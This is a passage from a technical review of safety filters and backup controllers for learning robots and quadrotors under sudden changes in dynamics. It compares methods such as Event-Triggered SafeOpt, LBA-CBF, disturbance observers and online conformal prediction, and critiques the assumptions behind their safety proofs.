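This is the height left after stopping, as in the barrier function for the braking car. If a regime change reduces b, the stored values become wrong in the same way.

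The same calculation also gives the backup controller, which applies the input that raises V fastest against the worst disturbance. A learning program may control the machine freely while V is positive, and the backup takes over when V reaches 0. In one test, Fisac and colleagues let an untrained program control a quadrotor in mid-air. The quadrotor went into free fall, and the backup stopped the fall with full thrust. About a minute later, the program could roughly follow its target path.

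### Checking the model in flight

This protection depends on the intervals for d containing the true disturbance, so Fisac and colleagues add a check between recalculations. The local confidence λ(x) is the probability, given all readings so far, that the true disturbance at the current state lies in the interval used to calculate V. It starts at 95 percent. If it falls below a threshold λ₀, the backup takes over even if V is still positive.

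The check works because surprising readings move the model's mean, while the interval used to calculate V stays frozen.

The hovering vehicle's model has 100 readings that average 0, and the interval for d is ±0.1 m/s. After the drop to −0.6 m/s, each new reading lowers the mean, which, ignoring noise, reaches −0.1 m/s after about 20 readings, or 0.4 seconds. Half of the probability then lies outside the interval, so λ is 0.5. With λ₀ = 0.5 and an immediate response, the vehicle survives if it hovers at 20 cm or higher.

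A threshold of 0.9 would trigger the handover after only six or seven readings. But if λ uses the standard deviation from before the new readings, as in Fisac and colleagues' experiments, noise alone would trigger it in more than half of all flights in still air.

The check also becomes slower as old data accumulate. With 10,000 old readings, the interval shrinks to ±0.01 m/s, but the mean needs 170 new readings, or 3.4 seconds, to reach the edge of the interval. A CUSUM test on the new readings alone doesn't have this problem.

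### The fan experiment

Fisac and colleagues tested the check with a small quadrotor that followed a slow up-and-down path indoors. They assumed a disturbance of at most 2 m/s² in either direction, which easily covered their model's errors in normal flight. About 45 seconds into the flight, they switched on a fan on the floor that blew sideways and slightly upwards at the quadrotor, so its effect was strongest near the floor. The quadrotor used some of its thrust to stay level in the airflow, and this disturbed its vertical motion.

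Without the check, the quadrotor hit the floor repeatedly. The safety values were still in use, but the fan had made them wrong. With the check, the program detected the mismatch near the floor, and the backup pulled the quadrotor away. This happened again when the target path led back down towards the fan.

The fan was a fairly favourable regime change because the airflow was weaker higher up, so the old model still worked there and the backup only had to climb. A failed motor, by contrast, affects the quadrotor at every height. Fisac and colleagues had switched off the recalculation of V for this test, so the backup also came from the old model, but it worked because climbing was still the right response.

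### Why the local check is a heuristic

Fisac and colleagues prove that if λ is at least λ₀, the backup keeps V from decreasing at the current state with at least that probability. The proof doesn't cover the next state, where the disturbance may be outside its interval. They therefore describe the check as a "useful heuristic effort" to keep the machine out of states where the model may be wrong.

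They also derive a stronger criterion. If the intervals are correct at every state with the same safety value, say V = 0.2, the backup can keep the machine's value from ever falling below 0.2, even if the intervals are wrong everywhere else. So the machine is safe if the intervals are correct at all states on at least one such level between zero and its present value. In the fan test, a level far enough above the floor would have met this criterion.

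The global version of the check calculates the probability that a sound level exists. This requires the joint probability that the intervals hold at many states, and the numerical methods that Fisac and colleagues cite can handle only about 25. The local check needs only one state and runs in real time.

Even the global version assumes that d is a fixed function of the state, which is no longer true when someone turns on a fan. Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time to the Gaussian process to handle slow changes, but they offer no guarantee for sudden ones.

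### Learning again

In another flight, Fisac and colleagues tested the whole cycle. The quadrotor collected data for 10 seconds, and the computer calculated a new disturbance model and new safety values in about 2 seconds. The new model was too optimistic. As the measured disturbances approached the edge of their intervals, the backup controller intervened several times and kept the quadrotor away from the floor. A model based on 20 seconds of data was accurate enough that the interventions stopped.

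Two seconds was enough because the model had only two state variables, height and vertical speed. Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021) work with a ten-variable quadcopter model in *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*. They split it into three smaller systems, start from the old safety values and first solve the problem on a coarse grid. In one comparison, this cut the update time from 3.1 hours to about 2 minutes. In simulated flights, updates took 206.6 seconds on average.

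During those minutes, the machine retreats to states with a higher safety value, where the disturbances still match the old intervals. This works when the disturbance comes from a fan on the floor, but if a motor has lost half its strength, there may be no such states.

The backup can also make learning harder. Suppose the hovering vehicle's motor strength b is unknown, so that h' = bu + d. Under full climb, u = 1, the controller can learn only the sum b + d from the readings. If the vehicle climbs at 0.5 m/s, the motor may be at half strength in still air, or at full strength against a push of −0.5 m/s. At u = 0, the vehicle would hover in the first case and sink at 0.5 m/s in the second. The controller can distinguish the two cases by varying the command between 0.5 and 1, which never makes the vehicle sink in either case.

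### Event-Triggered SafeOpt

Holzapfel and colleagues apply the cycle to a controller's settings instead of its individual commands. Their algorithm, Event-Triggered SafeOpt, tunes four gains of a small quadcopter's position controller. It chooses the gains before each flight and afterwards receives a score for how close the quadcopter came to a series of waypoints. A Gaussian process predicts the score for every combination of gains.

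The algorithm explores with SafeOpt for a fixed number of flights and then keeps the best setting it has found. Throughout, it compares each score with the prediction, using the trigger from *Event-Triggered Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization*. If the trigger fires, the next flight uses the backup, which is the manufacturer's default gains. The algorithm then deletes all its data except the score that set off the trigger and the backup's new score. It sets a new minimum acceptable score based on the backup's performance in the new regime and starts exploring again.

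For the most dangerous test, Holzapfel and colleagues multiplied the gains of the quadcopter's attitude controller, which controls its tilt, by a constant factor. This has the same effect as giving the controller a wrong value for the quadcopter's moment of inertia. The change always came after the fixed exploration phase. They compared their algorithm with two versions of SafeOpt, one that explored throughout and one that stopped exploring before the change:

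| Algorithm | Crashes in simulation (factor 0.65) | Crashes on hardware (factor 0.40) |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, explores throughout | 50 of 50 runs | 2 of 10 runs |
| SafeOpt, stops exploring | None | 2 of 10 runs |
| Event-Triggered SafeOpt | None | None |

In the simulation, SafeOpt explored with outdated data, trying gains that had been safe in the old regime until one of them crashed the quadcopter. Keeping a single setting prevented crashes in the simulation, but not always on hardware. Holzapfel and colleagues note that successive hardware flights influenced one another, even with a pause between them.

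The hardware result is encouraging but based on few runs. An algorithm that crashes in 20 percent of runs would complete ten runs without a crash about 11 percent of the time.

The algorithm restarted after only some of the changes. When the target path changed from a figure eight to an hourglass shape, the scores hardly changed and the trigger didn't fire. When the new path included changes in altitude, the trigger fired, and the algorithm found better gains than both versions of SafeOpt.

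### What the proof assumes

The safety proof for Event-Triggered SafeOpt applies SafeOpt's theorem within one regime. When the regime changes, the trigger fires and the algorithm returns to the backup controller, which the proof assumes is safe. SafeOpt's theorem then applies to the new regime. The proof also assumes that the trigger detects every relevant change and that the gains in use when the change happens don't crash the quadcopter in the new regime.

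The assumption about the gains is necessary because the algorithm receives a score only after a flight, so the quadcopter must complete at least one flight in the new regime with gains chosen for the old one. During that flight, Event-Triggered SafeOpt protects the quadcopter no better than the version of SafeOpt that had stopped exploring.

SafeOpt's theorem also holds only with a certain probability in each regime. If the chance of failure is 1 percent per regime, the chance of at least one failure across ten regimes can reach nearly 10 percent. The experiments used the constant β = 2 to speed up learning, a choice the theorem doesn't cover.

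The assumption about detection may also be wrong. If a setting becomes unsafe gradually, as the starting setting did in Li and colleagues' moving-disc test, each score may be too close to its prediction to fire the trigger. Holzapfel and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold can be large during exploration, because SafeOpt chooses settings whose scores are uncertain. The threshold also grows with time, so the trigger may miss changes in later rounds.

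To remedy this, they reduce the threshold by multiplying the part that allows for the model's uncertainty by 3/4 and the part that allows for noise by 1/4. For the hovering vehicle, two seconds after a reset, this would lower the threshold from 3.0 to 0.9 m/s. The trigger would then detect the drop to −0.6 within three or four readings on average, but it would also raise about four false alarms a second in still air, and there is no longer a proven limit on false alarms. False alarms are rarer when each reading summarises a whole flight, but each one makes the algorithm discard everything it has learned.

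Where the current controller gains might cause a crash, Holzapfel and colleagues suggest adding crash prevention from the GoSafe family of algorithms, which can switch to a safe controller in the middle of a trial. The system would then wait only a fraction of a flight before switching, rather than a whole one, but the program would again have to detect danger from sensor readings in a regime for which it has no data.

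### When any motor may have failed

One backup may not suit every failure. A quadcopter that loses its front left motor needs different commands from one that loses its rear right motor, so the controller has to identify the failed motor. Garg, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Free Neural Fault Detection and Isolation for Safe Control*, train a neural network to do this. It takes the quadcopter's position, rotation rates and motor commands over the last 100 steps, and outputs one number per motor, near 1 if the motor works and near 0 if it has failed. If the smallest number falls below 0.1, the safety filter switches to a barrier function for the failure of that motor. The barrier functions are also neural networks, trained in advance.

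The training data come from simulated flights in which one motor stops completely. They include every time since the failure from 0 to 100 steps, because the network has to recognise a failure even when only the last few steps show its effects.

A more common approach compares the measurements with a model's predictions. Garg and colleagues also trained networks that used these prediction errors. When the model was accurate, they were about as good as the network that used only measurements and commands. When the quadcopter's physical parameters, such as its inertia, changed by more than 40 percent, the networks that relied on a model became considerably less accurate, while the accuracy of the network without one hardly changed. The network without a model therefore has an advantage when the controller is still learning the dynamics.

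In the final test, motor 2 of a simulated Crazyflie, a small research quadcopter, stopped after one second. The program switched barrier functions, and the quadcopter stayed at a safe altitude. This was only one flight, and the quadcopter had plenty of room, since Garg and colleagues defined altitudes from 2 to 24 m as safe and forbade only those of 0.2 m or lower and 24.5 m or higher.

Garg and colleagues' safety theorem covers the filter for the failed quadcopter, but it doesn't limit how long the network may take to detect the failure or how far the quadcopter may fall before then. The theorem also requires a barrier function that meets its conditions at every state, whereas training checks them only at sampled states. The network was trained only on failures in which a single motor stops completely. Garg and colleagues leave multiple failures and motors that produce arbitrary thrust to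 future work.

### One estimator per fault pattern

In *Safe Control for Nonlinear Systems under Faults and Attacks*, Zhang, Li and Clark avoid waiting for a diagnosis. They consider faulty or hacked sensors that may report anything. The designer lists the possible fault patterns, each a set of sensors that may fail together. For a car, one pattern might be the satellite receiver and the lidar, because an attacker could deceive both at once.

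The controller runs one state estimator for each pattern of sensor faults, and each estimator ignores the sensors in its pattern. The safety filter has to satisfy the barrier condition for all the estimates together. Whichever pattern occurs, one estimator has ignored the faulty sensors from the start, so its estimate is sound and the filter already satisfies the barrier condition for it.

Suppose the hovering vehicle flies 20 cm above the floor of a duct that is 70 cm high. It has three altimeters, A, B and C, and A suddenly reports 2 m. The estimate without A is still 20 cm. The estimates without B and without C each average the wrong reading with a correct one, giving 110 cm. If the duct had no ceiling, the filter would act on the lowest estimate, which is the most cautious. But with the ceiling and α = 1, an estimate of 110 cm requires the vehicle to descend at 0.4 m/s or faster to get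 back below the ceiling, while an estimate of 20 cm forbids it to descend faster than 0.2 m/s, so no input satisfies both conditions.

To resolve such conflicts, Zhang and colleagues add an estimator for every pair of patterns. The estimator that ignores both A and B uses only C and gives 20 cm. This agrees with the estimate without A but differs by 90 cm from the estimate without B. The program therefore treats the estimate without B as dependent on a faulty sensor and drops it. It drops the estimate without C in the same way. If a conflict remains, it removes the estimates that fit their own sensors worst. Three patterns require six estimators, and ten require 55.

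The approach for failed actuators is similar. Each failure pattern has its own version of the dynamics, in which the failed actuators produce no output, and the filter looks for one input that is safe in all versions. Such an input may not exist, so Zhang and colleagues provide a test that can verify in advance, for polynomial systems, that one always does. The machine also needs spare actuators, because it must remain controllable after any of these failures.

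### Diagnosis that comes too late

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with controllers that first identify the fault and then adjust. In one simulation, a wheeled robot had to stay out of a forbidden region while an attacker added a constant error to one of its position sensors. The diagnosing controller identified the faulty sensor but still entered the region, which the researchers attribute to its slow response. Their method kept the robot out. However, the diagnosing controller in this test had no barrier filter, so the delay may not explain the whole difference.

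The second test is a fairer comparison, because both controllers used barrier functions. A simulated Boeing 747 had to keep its yaw rate, the speed at which its nose swings left or right, within narrow limits. The second of its three rudder servos failed at 2.5 seconds, and at 5 seconds the failure moved to the first. The diagnosing controller identified both failures correctly and recalculated its commands for the remaining servos, but the yaw rate left the limits after the first failure. The new method kept the yaw rate within them. The third servo worked throughout, so a command that relied on it could be safe under either failure.

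The theorem for sensor faults is much weaker than these results suggest. The 2022 preprint by Zhang and colleagues stated that the system stays safe forever with probability 1 − ε, where ε is the chance that the estimates are too inaccurate. The journal version, from 2025, guarantees safety only for a limited time T. If the input affects h directly, the probability is at least

(1 − ε) · (h₀/ζ) · e^(−ζT)

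where h₀ is the initial value of h minus a margin for estimation errors, and ζ is the largest value that h can take. With ζ = 1, h₀ = 0.5 and T = 10, this is about 0.00002, so the theorem guarantees practically nothing. The actual probability may be far higher. The result for failed actuators involves no probabilities, but it assumes a system without noise.

### When the change disables the backup

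A backup often uses the same motors and sensors as the main controller, so one failure can affect both. If the hovering vehicle's motor loses half its strength, full climb still lifts the vehicle at 0.5 m/s in still air. With a healthy motor and a push of −0.6 m/s, it climbs at 0.4 m/s. If both changes occur, it sinks at 0.1 m/s even under full climb. A designer who tested the backup against each change separately would have missed this failure.

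A backup that relies on measurements instead of a model can cope with more kinds of change. In a duct, a vehicle at full climb would eventually hit the ceiling. The backup could instead set u to five times the difference between a target height and the measured height. A steady push of 0.6 m/s up or down would then move the vehicle only 12 cm from its target, and the controller does not need the direction of the push as an input. But if the altimeter gets stuck at a reading above the target, the backup steers the vehicle into the floor.

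The controller can also monitor the backup. If the vehicle loses height under full climb, something is wrong with the backup, but an alarm is of little use without a second backup to switch to. Finding such a fault while the main controller still works is better, for example through regular test climbs. However, these tests detect a weak motor only after it has weakened, and they cannot rule out a failure that happens just as the wind changes.

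The remaining option is protection that does not depend on the machine. Fisac and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which a trained pilot could take over a learning helicopter by remote control, a car practised slides on an empty test track, and a quadrotor flew inside a safety net. The net and the track work no matter what fails on board, but only in places prepared for the test. A pilot can help only if the motors still respond, and Fisac and colleagues note that handing control to a pilot often leads to accidents.

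## Can a safety filter cover several possible regimes at once?

A backup controller takes over only after an alarm. The filter by Zhang, Li and Clark handles actuator failures without an alarm by searching for one input that is safe under every failure on the designer's list. A filter can also use recent data to rule out some of the listed regimes and enforce the barrier condition only for the rest. Whether this protects the machine just after a change depends on how readily the filter rules out a regime.

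### A bank of candidate models

LBA-CBF, short for Look-Back Adaptive Control Barrier Functions, is the filter by AL-Sunni and colleagues. The designer supplies a bank of complete models, for example one for every combination of wind, drag and mass on a grid. At each control step, the program does the following:

1. Every model predicts the present state from the previous state and input. The program squares the prediction errors, scaled so that positions and speeds count about equally.
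2. It adds up each model's errors over the last W steps.
3. It keeps every model whose total is at most η above the lowest total.
4. It applies the input closest to the proposed one that satisfies the barrier condition for all the models it has kept.

With η = 0, the filter keeps only the best-fitting model. If η is large enough, it keeps every model in the bank and becomes a robust filter, which never learns. Readings from an old regime disappear from the totals after W steps.

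The unknown parameters may enter the dynamics in any way, because the program only has to run the models. However, the size of the bank grows exponentially with the number of parameters. On a laptop processor, updating 11,341 models took 0.95 milliseconds, and updating 78,125 took 6.9 milliseconds. If the designer added two more parameters with seven values each to the smaller bank, it would have over 550,000 models. At that rate, an update would take about 50 milliseconds, more than the 20 milliseconds between control steps in the simulation.

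### Four conditions for safety

AL-Sunni and colleagues prove that the system stays in the safe set if it starts with all its barrier functions non-negative and four conditions hold at every step:

- The bank contains a sufficiently cautious model, whose barrier value is no higher than the true one for any available input.
- The tolerance η is large enough to keep that model.
- The regimes are compatible, so a switch does not by itself make an intermediate barrier function negative.
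- Some input satisfies the barrier condition for all the models that the filter has kept.

The proof is short. The applied input satisfies the condition for the cautious model, so it also satisfies the true one.

The bank doesn't need to contain the true model. For the hovering vehicle, a model with d = −0.7 is cautious enough when the true push is −0.6 m/s. But if the motor's strength b is also unknown, the model has to be cautious for both climbing and descending commands. A model with b = 0.9 underestimates both the climb and the descent a healthy motor produces, so it is cautious enough only if its d is at least 0.1 m/s below the true push.

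The fourth condition is in tension with the second, because each additional model can only shrink the set of allowed inputs. Suppose the vehicle flies in a duct and the filter keeps one model with d = −0.6 and another with d = 0.6. With α = 1, staying off the floor requires u ≥ 0.6 − h, and staying below a ceiling at height H requires u ≤ H − h − 0.6. An input can satisfy both only if the duct is at least 1.2 m high.

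### How much tolerance a sudden drop requires

AL-Sunni and colleagues prove that a sufficient η exists whenever the bank contains a cautious model, but that value of η isn't available to the controller. They choose η by experiment.

The hovering vehicle illustrates the theorem's requirements. Suppose its bank contains two models, d = 0 and d = −0.6, and the window holds 25 readings, or half a second. A model's total is the sum of its squared errors over the window. In still air, the total for d = −0.6 averages 9 more than the total for d = 0, with a standard deviation of 3. The difference between the totals is half the sum of the CUSUM scores for the same readings, so the filter uses the same evidence as the alarm.

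| Tolerance η | Share of steps in still air at which the filter keeps d = −0.6 | Time after the drop until it keeps d = −0.6 with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.46 s |
| 3 | 2% | 0.38 s |
| 9 | 50% | 0.20 s |
| 16 | 99% | None |

At the first step after the drop, the window contains only readings from still air, so the filter keeps d = −0.6 exactly as often as it would without the drop. A tolerance that satisfies the theorem at that step must therefore also keep this model in still air. With η = 16, the vehicle rests at about 60 cm, as it does with the filter that assumes d ≥ −0.6 from the start. With η = 0, it settles almost on the floor, and the drop makes it hit the floor immediately.

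A designer can choose a small η and add height to cover the delay, as with an alarm. The theorem by AL-Sunni and colleagues does not include such a margin, so the designer would have to justify it separately.

### Filters that estimate a disturbance

AL-Sunni and colleagues compared LBA-CBF with four other filters. The simplest, the robust filter, always allows for the worst disturbance within a known bound, as the hovering vehicle's filter does with its assumed bound of d ≥ −0.6.

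A disturbance observer estimates the disturbance from the difference between the machine's motion and the model's prediction. In the version by Wang and Xu (2022), in *Disturbance Observer-based Robust Control Barrier Functions*, the estimation error e changes according to

e' = −ae − d'

for a single disturbance like the push on the hovering vehicle. Here a is the observer's gain, and d' is the rate at which the true disturbance changes. The first term shrinks the error, while changes in the disturbance create new error. Instead of h alone, the filter protects

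βh − ½e²

where β is a positive constant. If this quantity stays non-negative, so does h. The proof needs known limits on d and on its rate of change, which we can call ω.

For the hovering vehicle with α = 1, the smallest margin that the theorem permits is ω/(a − 0.5). With a = 33 per second, the bandwidth in the simulation by AL-Sunni and colleagues, the margin depends on how quickly the push changes. If the push falls by 0.6 m/s over ten minutes, ω is 0.001 m/s per second, and without sensor noise the vehicle could rest less than a tenth of a millimetre above the floor. If the same fall takes 0.02 seconds, ω is 30 m/s per second and the vehicle has to rest 92 cm above the floor, higher than with the robust filter. No finite ω covers an instant jump.

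The observer responds much better than this margin suggests. Its error after the drop shrinks within a few hundredths of a second, and without noise the vehicle would lose only 1.6 cm of height. But the vehicle's sensor is noisy, and an observer this fast averages so few readings that its estimate has a standard deviation of 0.28 m/s. A margin of two standard deviations would put the vehicle at 56 cm.

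Another baseline is based on L1 adaptive control, which runs a predictor alongside the machine. It adjusts an estimated disturbance until the prediction matches the measured motion, then passes the estimate through a low-pass filter before the controller uses it. The filter lets the estimate adapt quickly without passing its rapid changes on to the motors.

The fourth baseline comes from Cohen and Belta (2022), in *High Order Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions*. They assume constant unknown parameters within a known set. An estimator repeatedly adjusts its values to fit stored data, and the filter subtracts a margin based on the largest error still possible:

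ν(t) = ν₀ exp(−γ ∫ λ dt)

ν₀ is the largest possible error at the start, γ is the speed of learning, and λ measures how informative the stored data are. Since λ is never negative, ν can only shrink. Like the parameter sets of Lopez and colleagues, it cannot grow back after a jump.

### Twenty-six flights through reversing wind

In the simulation, a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane descends through five gates, each a 0.84 m gap between two round obstacles. A sideways wind reverses instantly at three heights, all beside obstacles. An unknown payload adds 30 percent to the quadrotor's mass throughout the flight. The proposed commands lead straight to the goal, so the filter alone must keep the quadrotor from hitting the obstacles.

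The flights with each filter started from the same 26 random points. LBA-CBF used a window of five steps, or 0.1 seconds, and a bank of 11,341 models. The table also includes a filter with a fixed model and one that received the true parameters.

| Filter | No collision | Reached the goal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| True parameters | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LBA-CBF, η = 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Robust adaptive (Cohen and Belta) | 88% | 100% | 88% |
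| L1 adaptive | 69% | 92% | 62% |
| Disturbance observer | 62% | 100% | 62% |
| Robust | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed model | 46% | 0% | 0% |

LBA-CBF also succeeded on every run with η = 0.01 and η = 0.05. With the robust filter, the vehicle never collided because it climbed out of the arena within 0.35 seconds and did not return. The robust adaptive filter kept the vehicle far from the obstacles and, by AL-Sunni and colleagues' measure, changed the proposed commands about nine times as much as LBA-CBF with η = 0.

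LBA-CBF completed 26 runs without a failure, which is strong evidence that it does better here than the L1 and disturbance-observer filters. It is weaker evidence that LBA-CBF is safe in general, since a filter that fails in 11 percent of runs would still complete 26 without a failure about one time in twenty. The robust adaptive filter's 88 percent success rate corresponds to three failures. If the robust adaptive filter and LBA-CBF were equally safe and had three failures between them, all three would be the robust adaptive filter's about one time in eight.

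### Why the other filters collided

The three adaptive baselines estimated the payload's effect as an unknown force, like wind. But with 30 percent more mass, the same thrust also produces only 77 percent of the acceleration. A constant force can match this effect at one level of thrust, but the error returns when the thrust changes. LBA-CBF's bank included the extra mass, so its models could predict the effect.

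A further test suggests that this mattered a great deal. The prediction error stayed high with a bank of only five models, but fell when AL-Sunni and colleagues added mass as a parameter, which expanded the bank to 25 models. Adding other parameters then brought little improvement for windows of five steps or more. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of modelling the payload as well as the benefit of looking back over a short window.

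Robust filters can also allow for an unknown response to the input. *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Control Systems with Uncertainty* (Cohen, Belta and Tron, 2022) does this with a set of possible parameters that shrinks as data arrive. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Daş, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) predicts what a backup controller would do under the estimated parameters and tightens the safety conditions to cover the estimation error. Neither method was among the baselines.

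When they found no admissible input, all the filters applied the proposed command, which ignored the obstacles. Every collision by the adaptive baselines followed such a moment near an obstacle. A fallback that braked or climbed might have prevented some of these collisions, so the success rates depend partly on the choice of fallback, which is not part of the filters' theories.

The robust filter was also at a disadvantage because it applied its worst-case condition only to the total thrust, while LBA-CBF and the adaptive baselines also used a condition that tilts the quadrotor sideways around obstacles. LBA-CBF with the whole bank in force would have been a closer comparison, but AL-Sunni and colleagues report no such run.

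### Success without the theorem

The headline results use η = 0, so the filter considered only the best-fitting model. No model in the bank had the true drag, mass or sideways wind, and the best-fitting model was not necessarily cautious. Just after a reversal, models with the old wind also still fit the data in the window better. The theorem therefore may not apply to these flights, especially in the tenth of a second after each reversal.

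The quadrotor had some room for such errors. AL-Sunni and colleagues measured its closest approach to any obstacle on the original course and several random variations. The median was 15 cm with the true parameters, 17 cm with η = 0, 21 cm with η = 0.01 and 27 cm with η = 0.05. Clearance increased with the tolerance η, although all three settings succeeded on nearly every start.

### A real quadrotor and a race car

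AL-Sunni and colleagues then flew a Crazyflie quadrotor using 250,000 models of the sideways forces on it. The window was three steps and η was again 0. In one test, the quadrotor hovered beside an obstacle while a fan pushed it closer. It crashed after about 8 seconds with a fixed model, but hovered safely for more than twice as long with LBA-CBF. In another test, it flew past the obstacle to a goal. It stayed in the safe set in all eight flights with LBA-CBF, but left the set in six of eight with the fixed model.

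In the hardware test closest to a regime change, a quadrotor carried a payload on a rope. LBA-CBF kept the quadrotor safe while the payload swung, and it also adapted when the researchers cut the rope in flight. But cutting the rope removed a disturbance, which may be easier to handle than a sudden new one. The fixed model could not be tested on the release because it had already violated the constraint with the payload attached.

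On a small race car, the bank of models covered 10,000 combinations of tyre stiffness and friction. A predictive controller used the best-fitting model to plan 20 steps ahead under a barrier condition. The car completed six laps on slippery plastic tyres and five on rubber ones. With a fixed model identified on rubber tyres, it crashed on the plastic tyres and even on the rubber ones. The car kept the same tyres throughout each run, so these tests show that the method can learn unknown friction, but not how it handles a sudden loss of grip.

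### Parameters that may vary

A filter can also cover a continuous range of regimes without a bank. Pati and Yong (2023), in *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Control Affine Systems with Time-Varying Parametric Uncertainties*, require known limits on the parameters θ and on their rate of change θ'. The safe set itself may depend on θ, so h changes at the rate

h' = (∂h/∂x) (f(x, θ) + g(x, θ)u) + (∂h/∂θ) θ'

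The filter has to satisfy the barrier condition for every θ and θ' within the limits. If the parameters enter linearly, the program can find the exact worst case by linear programming. Otherwise it bounds each term separately, which is more cautious.

A jump can be a problem only if the last term is nonzero. The hovering vehicle's h is its height, which does not depend on the push, so the term is zero. Any jump within the limits is then harmless, and the filter is the familiar one that lets the vehicle rest at 60 cm. The braking car's h includes the stopping distance, so h drops at once when the brakes suddenly weaken, and a change that sudden exceeds any finite limit on θ'.

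Pati and Yong mention that some systems can avoid this by using the smallest value of h over all possible parameters. For the car, this means always keeping enough distance to stop with the weakest possible brakes. The safe set then does not depend on θ, so it does not matter how fast θ changes.

They also warn that estimating θ does not necessarily help, because without a bound on the estimation error, the filter must still cover the worst case. In one of their simulations, a filter that enforced safety only for the estimated parameters could let the system leave the true safe set. The same objection applies to LBA-CBF with η = 0, which uses an estimate without an error bound.

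According to AL-Sunni and colleagues, a later version by Pati and Yong (2025) adds set-membership estimation to reduce this caution. Allowing for a sudden jump between two readings would undo most of this reduction, as it would with dilated parameter sets. Diget, Kim and Sloth (2026), in *Safety Critical Control of a System With Element-Wise Estimation*, derive an error bound for time-varying parameters and use it in a robust adaptive filter, but their method also assumes limited variation.

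### A neural network with an error margin

The methods so far need a list of models or a formula with unknown parameters. In *Neural Barriers*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) instead train a small neural network during operation to predict whatever their basic model leaves out. The controller runs 100 times a second, but the network updates only twice a second. To cover the delay, the program compares recent predictions with measurements ten times a second and sets an error margin D. The filter then assumes the worst error within D.

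Pan and colleagues prove a margin of this form for a chosen level of confidence:

D = L/2 + (L_h + 2)q

Here q is a margin for errors in the predicted state, L_h limits how steeply the network's output varies, and L limits how fast the model's error can change over time. The idea is that a model with a large error now must soon produce a visible error in the predicted state, unless its error changes quickly. A regime change makes the model's error jump, so no finite L applies. The proof also treats the unknown dynamics at two moments as the same function of the state, so it does not cover even gradual changes in that function, although Pan and colleagues allow them in the problem they pose.

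In simulation, the proven margin was very cautious. A robot had to follow a circle that ran through a forbidden region, while an unknown force alternated smoothly between pulling it in and pushing it out. With the proven margin and online learning, the robot stayed 2.6 m from the region on average, compared with 1.6 m with a robust filter. With an approximate margin, it stayed 0.4 m away and never entered it in ten runs. With a tuned version of Cohen and Belta's filter, the robot spent 42.5 percent of the time inside the region.

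Pan and colleagues set the approximate margin to contain the true error only 60 percent of the time, because a wider margin made the controller too cautious at the start. At 100 steps a second, the error may then exceed the margin at 40 steps every second. At first the margin contained the error less than 60 percent of the time, and it reached that target only after about ten seconds of data.

Flights with a 38-gram quadrotor used a higher target of 90 percent. The quadrotor flew a figure eight around two obstacles while fans blew across part of the path at 7.6 m/s, and it had to stay at least 1 m from the centre of each obstacle. The neural versions violated this limit 0.4 to 1.4 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for Cohen and Belta's filter and 0.06 percent for the robust one. The quadrotor came about 12 cm too close with 4 seconds of data before its first training, and about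 half a centimetre too close with 20 seconds. The fans stayed on throughout, so the quadrotor met changing wind by flying in and out of the airflow.

### A predictive controller that reacts to surprise

Nuchkrua and Boonto (2026), in *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees*, did simulate an abrupt switch. Their controller plans ten steps ahead with a learned model and calculates the surprise of each new measurement:

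S = −ln p(measurement)

where p is the probability density that the model assigned to it. An improbable measurement has a high S. The controller then updates its model and tightens each safety constraint by a margin proportional to S.

They prove that the model's parameters change by at most a fixed amount per step, that the planner can always find another plan, and that each constraint holds with a stated probability. These results assume that the model's estimation error stays bounded during adaptation and that the margin covers the error in the next prediction. When the regime switches, the margin still reflects the surprise from the old regime, so it may be too small to cover that error.

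Nuchkrua and Boonto describe faster learning after a surprise, but the theorem that limits the parameter changes requires the learning rate to stay below a cap that falls as S rises. The theorem also assumes that S is never negative, but a probability density can exceed 1, which makes S negative. With the noise in their simulation, S is about −6 for a perfect prediction. Unless the program corrects for this, the margin becomes negative and loosens the constraints. The safety proof also allows a margin that covers only one standard deviation of the prediction error, which a Gaussian error exceeds about a third of the time.

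In the simulation, the dynamics of a system with two state variables switched at step 300. The surprise rose sharply, the controller updated its model, and tracking recovered while the states and inputs stayed within their limits. A controller with a fixed model had a lasting tracking error.

The switch posed little danger, however. The first variable followed a wave between −1 and 1, well within its limits of −3 and 3. At the top of the wave, with the second variable at zero, the old model mispredicts the next step by only about 0.09. The linear part of the dynamics is also stable in both regimes and damps disturbances faster after the switch.

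## Do error margins calibrated online protect the system right after a change?

Most of the error margins described so far rest on assumptions about the unknown dynamics, such as a kernel, a bank of models or a limit on how fast the dynamics change. Online conformal prediction doesn't need these assumptions. It widens the margin after each miss (an error larger than the margin) and narrows it otherwise, and its guarantee holds for any bounded sequence of errors, even across a sudden change in the dynamics. But the guarantee covers only the long-run share of misses, while a vehicle 10 cm above the floor needs an adequate margin within a fraction of a second after a change.

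### Widening after a miss, narrowing after a hit

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to set a margin for its next prediction. The basic version sets the margin at, for example, the value that 90 percent of the past errors do not exceed. If the past errors and the next one are equally likely to come in any order, the next one has about a 90 percent chance of staying within the margin. A sudden change in the dynamics breaks this condition because the errors after it follow a different distribution.

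Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, removed the condition by correcting the method after every prediction. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, apply the correction directly to the margin q:

q ← q + η(miss − α)

Here "miss" is 1 if the latest error exceeded q and 0 otherwise, η is the step size, and α is the target miss rate. (The barrier constant, also written α, stays at 1 per second.) With η = 0.02 and α = 0.1, a miss widens the margin by 0.018 and a hit narrows it by 0.002, so nine hits offset one miss.

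The proof of the guarantee is short. Suppose every error lies between 0 and B, and so does the first margin.

1. Adding up all the updates shows that the total change in q equals η times the sum of (miss − α).
2. If q reaches B, no error can exceed it, so the next update is a hit and lowers q. If q falls below 0, every error exceeds it, so the next update raises q. The total change in q can therefore never be larger than B + η.
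3. Dividing by η and by the number of steps T gives

|share of misses − α| ≤ (B + η) / (ηT)

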